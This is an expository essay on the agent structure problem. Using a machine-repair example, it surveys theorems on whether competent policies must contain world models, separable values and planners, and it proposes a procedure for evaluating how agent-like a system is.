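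We could not find an error by examining either the model or the planner alone. The true share of machines with fault A depends on how the agent plans, so we can't make the model accurate first and then attach any planner. Meulemans and colleagues make the same point about their universes, where changing an agent's planning method or prior changes the true universe it is trying to predict.

The parts of an embedded agent can also come into conflict. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that wants to save the world and creates a subsystem to make money to fund this. The subsystem may propose plans that make more money by destroying the world. Our list of parts includes a planner but doesn't specify what to do if the planner's search produces another planner with different values.

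Dividing an agent into values, a world model and a planner is a good first approximation when the world responds only to the agent's actions and nothing alters the agent. It is a poor approximation when other agents can read or copy the agent's program, or when the agent can rewrite itself. In those cases, a designer could ask which program would do best if placed in the world, as Orseau and Ring propose. *Embedded Agency* objects that an embedded agent can't step outside the universe to answer such a question. This objection applies more strongly to the agent's own reasoning than to the designer's, because a designer can at least compare programs before running one. But the proposal scores whole programs, as bounded optimality does, and the best one need not contain a separate model, planner or set of values.

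## Judging how close an actual system comes to the ideal

The best program for a task doesn't have to contain a separate value representation, world model and planner, so good performance doesn't prove that a system has these parts. The ideal is partly about structure, and although we can usually measure a system's results, it is much less clear how much we can learn from them about its structure.

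### The agent structure problem

Researchers call this the agent structure problem. According to Dovetail, Scott Garrabrant raised it in a short post in 2019, and John Wentworth later drew attention to it by offering a bounty for progress. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* sketches what a theorem might look like:

1. Choose a class of environments and a class of policies.
2. Run every policy in every environment for t steps, and measure how far its overall performance falls short of the ideal.
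3. Discard every policy whose shortfall is more than ε or whose description is longer than ℓ.
4. Ask how much agent structure the remaining policies must have.

The limit on length, which is there to remove long lookup tables, must still leave room for the description of a real agent.

Let S(π) be a policy's degree of agent structure, with 1 for an ideal agent and perhaps 0 for a lookup table. The theorem Altair hopes for would supply a function f such that every remaining policy satisfies

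S(π) ≥ f(t, ε, ℓ)

with f approaching 1 as the policies run for longer and the limits on shortfall and length become tighter. Given a system's size, running time and performance, a developer could then calculate the least agent structure it must have.

Nobody can prove or refute this claim yet, because most of its terms are undefined. Altair leaves open which environments to include, how to weight them, how to score a policy across all of them, and how to describe a policy's internal structure as well as its behaviour. The largest gap is in S. Altair specifies that it gives each policy a number, but not how to calculate it. Even if all the terms were defined, the limit might depend on which quantity changes first, or some policies might perform perfectly in the long run with no agent structure.

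Dovetail would welcome either answer to the question of whether good performance implies agent structure. If it does, researchers could use ordinary training metrics to tell how agentic a system must be. If it doesn't, there may be reliable, useful systems that aren't agents, and Dovetail expects these to be less dangerous.

One of Altair's weaker alternatives is that well-performing policies end up containing a model of their particular environment. Most of the theorems are about this claim.

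### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt is a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the system as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model of the system, with each action standing for the states that lead to it.

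But a deterministic policy can choose the same action in every state. An agent that repaired every machine for fault A, whatever it observed, would count as a model of the machine. A useful theorem has to assume a harder task and show that the agent has something that can make predictions.

### Reading a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues start from an agent that can pursue many different goals on request. Its environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see. The transition probabilities are fixed, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

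The method for extracting a model is to ask the agent to choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose the workshop keeps a practice machine that everyone knows has fault A, so the only uncertainty is what the test will read. We give the agent the following goal, for some number k:

- press the left button, test the machine ten times and get at most k readings of "A", or
- press the right button, test it ten times and get more than k readings of "A".

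The agent's first action commits it to one of these. With a test that is 90% accurate, the probabilities are:

| k | At most k readings of "A" | More than k readings of "A" | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Right |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Right |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |

With 10 tests, an ideal agent switches to the left button at k = 9. The algorithm subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of tests, which gives an accuracy estimate of 0.85. With 100 tests, the agent switches at k = 90 and the estimate is 0.895. We never see a test result or look inside the agent. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

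For a transition with true probability P, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| True probability | Depth | Failure rate | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.0065 |

The third row shows, surprisingly, that an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could must still encode an accurate model, provided it does this well on very long goals. The last row shows that the error for a rare event can be more than six times the probability itself, so an agent could meet this standard and still be badly wrong about a one-in-a-thousand disaster.

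Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 with the least experience to 0.034 with the most. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the worst-case guarantee put no useful limit on it.

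The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model from behaviour alone. But the researchers had built the agents to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent built without a model would develop one.

### Why one-step agents are an exception

The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing about any single transition probability from an agent that is ideal only for goals it must achieve immediately. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If it repairs for A, we can infer only that this repair is at least as likely to work as any other. That would be true whether every repair always worked or none ever did.

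This also explains the weakness of the good regulator theorem. A constant policy can be good enough when only the next step matters, but it fails on tasks that require the agent to compare long sequences of events.

### Changing the environment instead of the goal

An earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), keeps the goal fixed and changes the environment. An evaluator tests an agent under many interventions, such as fixing a variable, shifting it or hiding an observation. The evaluator knows the agent's utility function and tells the agent which intervention is in force. If the agent responds ideally to all these interventions and their mixtures, its choices are enough to identify the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that affects utility.

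We can apply the idea to the repair problem by treating the choice of plan as a single decision. Suppose the owner controls the share of machines with fault A and gradually raises it from 50%. As before, an agent with the right model stops testing when the share reaches 81%, which is the test's accuracy times the value of a late repair. If the agent stops at 72%, the test's accuracy in its model must be 80%.

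When regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. Weak causal links may be missing from the recovered diagram. The theorem covers "almost all" environments rather than all of them, because a variable's effects occasionally cancel out. For example, a variable that changes only the spread of an outcome, not its average, may never change the best decision.

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't alter the variables that determine its utility, which excludes most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of their result without this assumption.

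Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems to show that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. An agent might know exactly how each action changes the machine and its status light without knowing which controls the other. That knowledge is enough to pursue any goal in that workshop, but not to predict what happens when someone disconnects the light.

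Both methods assume that we can query the policy exactly and as often as we like, but in practice an evaluator sees a limited number of choices. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments would be enough to recover a causal model from such samples.

### Agents that act at random

A deterministic agent must commit to one answer, but many real systems choose actions at random from a distribution. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these systems, provided their failure rate is below one half. The restriction is necessary for this method because an agent that tosses a coin at every either-or question succeeds at least half as often as the ideal agent, so it would meet a standard of one half without knowing anything.

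Randomness makes the recovered model less precise. For a probability of 0.5, goals of depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.04, the bound on the error rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A goal such as "exactly five of ten readings are 'A'" can be met by 252 sequences of readings, but Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences each are enough for a deterministic agent. On the practice machine, we could ask the agent to choose between r correct readings in a row and one incorrect reading. If the test is 90% accurate, the probability is 0.109 for 21 correct readings in a row, 0.098 for 22, and 0.1 for one incorrect reading. An ideal agent therefore switches to the incorrect reading at r = 22, from which we can infer that the accuracy is between about 0.897 and 0.901. In general, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the original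 1/√n.

### Average performance and memory

The requirement that an agent do well on every goal is unrealistic, as the agents in the experiment showed. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only low regret on average over a specified set of questions. Each question is a bet between two outcomes. Let the margin m be the distance of the true probability from one half, and let w be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. Its regret, as a share of the best possible success rate, is then

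w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

A wrong bet adds little regret when the two outcomes are almost equally likely, and much more when one is nearly certain. If average regret is 1%, the agent can bet wrongly in at most 1.5% of its choices when the likelier outcome has a probability of at least 0.75. In a fully observed environment, this limit is enough to recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices to within a small average error.

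Nayebi also proves that some agents must have memory. Suppose our agent tests an ordinary machine once, the display goes blank, and we ask it to bet on whether a second test would read "A". The probability of an "A" is 0.84 if the first reading was "A" and 0.21 if it was "B". The agent sees the same blank display in both cases, but it should bet on "A" in the first and against it in the second. An agent that has forgotten the first reading can do no better than always bet on "A", and its regret, averaged over the two cases, is 36%. An agent with lower regret must therefore remember something about the first reading.

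Simple bets don't reveal an agent's exact predictions, because an agent that gives "A" a probability of 0.84 makes the same choice as one that gives it 0.6. To separate them, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An owner's preferences between lotteries revealed the value of a late repair in the same way. With lotteries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an ideal agent that gives "A" a probability of 0.84 prefers betting on "A" to entering any of the first eight lotteries, so the estimate of its probability is 0.8. For K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the estimates is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²).

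These conclusions depend on what the bets cover. If "A" is nearly always the right bet, an agent that always bets "A" can have low regret, and the problem with the good regulator theorem arises again. Even an agent that does perfectly on the bets may not track distinctions they don't test.

### Two results for hidden states

Cifuentes and Nayebi both extend their results to environments that the agent can't fully see, but they prove different things.

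| | Cifuentes | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|
| What the goals are about | True states, even if the agent can't see them | Future observations |
| What good performance implies | The agent's choices reveal the hidden transition probabilities | The agent's memory separates histories that call for opposite, confident bets |
| Further result | None for goals about observations | With lotteries, the agent's choices also reveal its predictions |

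Cifuentes's theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because an agent that moves at random will eventually reach any state and take any action there. The only decision that matters is the first one, when the agent chooses between the two goals. To choose well, it must know the relevant probability, but it doesn't have to recognise the state or even notice when it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about observations, an ideal agent in such an environment wouldn't need to know the hidden probabilities at all. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the result, because moving at random takes a long time.

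Nayebi's theorem is more useful for judging actual systems, because we can settle a bet about observations without knowing the hidden state. We learn less about the environment from it, since two different sets of hidden states can produce the same observations, but we do learn what the agent can predict and what it must remember.

### A result about internal structure

The theorems so far are about the information in a policy. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from Dovetail's research fellowship, proves a result about the machinery that produces the policy. It treats each policy as a finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and moves between a limited number of internal states. Its final state determines its action.

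The environment grows in stages, with new states and goals at each stage. A policy's performance is the sum of its success probabilities over all starting states and goals, and its robustness is how fast this sum grows. A finite lookup table will eventually lack entries for new cases. If it takes a default action whenever it has no entry, its performance can't grow faster than that of a policy that always takes that action.

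A policy that is more robust than every constant policy must therefore take each of at least two different actions in infinitely many cases, so it can't be a finite table. A finite automaton can do this only by returning to earlier states, so it must contain at least two separate loops, one for each action.

This does let us infer structure from behaviour, and the post also reports a similar result for automata with a simple form of memory. But the structure is far from an agent's. A machine that reads a long series of test results and makes repairs based on the last one has two such loops, yet it has no values, makes no predictions and compares no plans. The post presents the result as a starting point.

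### Containing a model and planning with it

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Because the theorem applies to any architecture, it would apply even to an enormous table that listed a good choice for every goal. We could extract the test's accuracy from such a table, although the table would never calculate anything with it.

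These theorems only partly address the agent structure problem, because they show that general competence requires information about the world but not that this information sits in a separate part. They do rule out achieving general competence without such information, as some developers of model-free systems had hoped to do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how conditional prediction can unify world modelling and policy learning without separate models. There may be no clear answer to where such a system keeps its world model.

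Interpretability researchers can look for a system's world model with probes, which are small programs trained to predict facts about the environment from a network's internal activity. They can then alter that activity and see whether the system's choices change as if the facts had changed. Probes may find knowledge that doesn't show in the system's behaviour because its planner is poor. But Richens and colleagues warn that a probe trained on labelled examples may itself contain part of the world model. Probes may also need retraining when the system or its environment changes.

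### Separating values from the planner

Recovering a world model from behaviour requires knowing the goal. The problem is harder when the goal is unknown, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) analyse this case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. They ask whether we can work out R and p from the policy p(R), even if we know the policy and the environment perfectly.

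We can't, because any policy is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Suppose our agent tests first and follows the reading. One explanation is that it wants the machine repaired and chooses the plan with the highest expected utility. Another is that it wants the machine to stay broken and chooses the plan with the lowest:

| Plan | Expected utility if it wants a repair | Expected utility if it wants a broken machine |
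|---|---|---|
| Test and follow the reading | **0.81** (highest) | **−0.81** (lowest) |
| Repair for A at once | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Repair for B at once | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Test and do the opposite | 0.09 | −0.09 |

Both agents would also respond the same way to a change in the machine, the test or the deadline, so watching them in more environments wouldn't distinguish them. A third explanation is that the agent has no preferences and its planner always produces this policy.

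The obvious reply is that the perverse explanation is needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a short instruction, so the perverse pair is about as simple as the sensible one. The pair with no preferences may be simpler than either, because it needs little more than a description of the policy. A realistic account of a human, with all our biases, is likely to be more complex than this degenerate one. (These comparisons depend on the programming language, as they did for Solomonoff's prior, so the claim is about reasonable languages.)

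The difference would matter if someone changed one part of the agent. If an ordinary planner replaced the perverse one, the agent that wants a broken machine would start leaving machines broken. To rule out this explanation, we need an assumption that doesn't come from observation, such as that the planner tends to choose what the agent wants. This seems reasonable for a system that developers trained to succeed, but it is less safe for people, who make systematic mistakes.

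### Separating values from the model

Even if we know that an agent plans well, we may not be able to infer its values and beliefs separately from its behaviour. Levine notes that many combinations of a model and a goal can produce the same behaviour. The agent that stopped testing when the share of fault A reached 72% is an example. We concluded that it believed the test to be 80% accurate, but only because we knew that it valued a late repair at 0.9. It would stop at the same point if it valued a late repair at 0.8 and believed the test to be 90% accurate, because only the product of the two numbers affects the choice.

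If we don't know how well the agent plans either, there are three quite different explanations for why it repairs for A at once:

| Value of a late repair | Believed accuracy | Planner | Value it gives to testing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | Looks two steps ahead | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 60% | Looks two steps ahead | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 90% | Looks one step ahead | 0 |

Each agent prefers the 0.6 it expects from an immediate repair. The first is impatient, the second distrusts the test and the third is short-sighted.

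This uncertainty limits predictions too. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt derive bounds on what a competent agent will do after its environment changes, given only observations of its past behaviour. The bounds rule out an action only in some cases. For example, if a competent agent tests first when 70% of machines have fault A, it must value testing at 0.7 or more, so it will also test at 65%, but we can't tell what it will do at 85%.

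### Programs that act alike

Even complete knowledge of an agent's values and beliefs wouldn't show that it stores them separately. For example, a program could store only the number 0.81. If one of the faults has a probability above 0.81, the program makes the repair for that fault immediately. Otherwise, it tests first. This program makes the same choices as one that stores the test's accuracy and the value of a late repair, and plans with both. It also adapts correctly when the share of machines with each fault changes.

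The difference between the two programs appears when we alter them. If the workshop buys a better test, we only need to update the test's accuracy in the separated program, but we have to recalculate the single number in the other. For any program with separate parts, some program without them behaves identically, so no purely behavioural test can establish that the parts are separate.

### A procedure for judging a system

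The evaluator should first specify the boundary of the system, the goals and how to score them, the environments and their weights, the computing budget and any outside help. It also helps to work out in advance how well a constant policy, a finite table and a one-step planner would do on the same tasks. If they do as well as the system, the tasks are too easy to support any conclusion about its structure.

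The evaluator can then change one thing at a time:

| Hold fixed | Vary | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | The goal, including goals with many steps | The system's choices encode the transition probabilities, within the error bound |
| The goal | The environment, telling the system what has changed | Its choices encode a causal model of whatever affects the goal |
| The goal and the latest observation | Earlier observations | Its memory keeps the distinctions that the task needs |
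| The type of goal | The size of the environment, without limit | It isn't a finite table with a default action |
| Everything outside the system | One internal quantity, such as a stored probability | That quantity has the role we thought it had |

The first four rows rest on theorems, and each theorem has its own conditions. A failure rate compares the system with the best possible performance, which the evaluator has to know or estimate. This is easy for a practice machine but may be impossible for a system that understands its environment better than the evaluator does. No finite series of tests can prove the fourth row, because a large enough lookup table could pass all of them. Checking the last row requires access to the system's internals.

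For example, suppose the agent repairs every machine for A at once. We can offer it a choice between betting on a single reading from the practice machine and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. If it prefers the bet until the lottery's chance reaches about 60%, it distrusts the test. If it switches at about 90%, its model is accurate and something else explains the repairs.

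We can then set the goal ourselves and score a late repair at 0.9. If the agent now tests first, it was impatient before. If it still repairs at once, we can give it a reading that doesn't take a step. An agent that follows a reading it is given but never uses a step to get one probably has a short-sighted planner. These conclusions assume the agent adopts the goals we give it and tries to achieve them, which we can't prove with these tests.

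Because S has no definition, the results don't combine into a single degree of agent structure, but the evaluator can report on each part separately. The evaluator might report that this agent's predictions about the test are accurate to within 0.05, that it appears to plan only one step ahead, that it follows the goals it receives, assuming it isn't perverse, and that nobody has yet checked whether it stores any of this separately.
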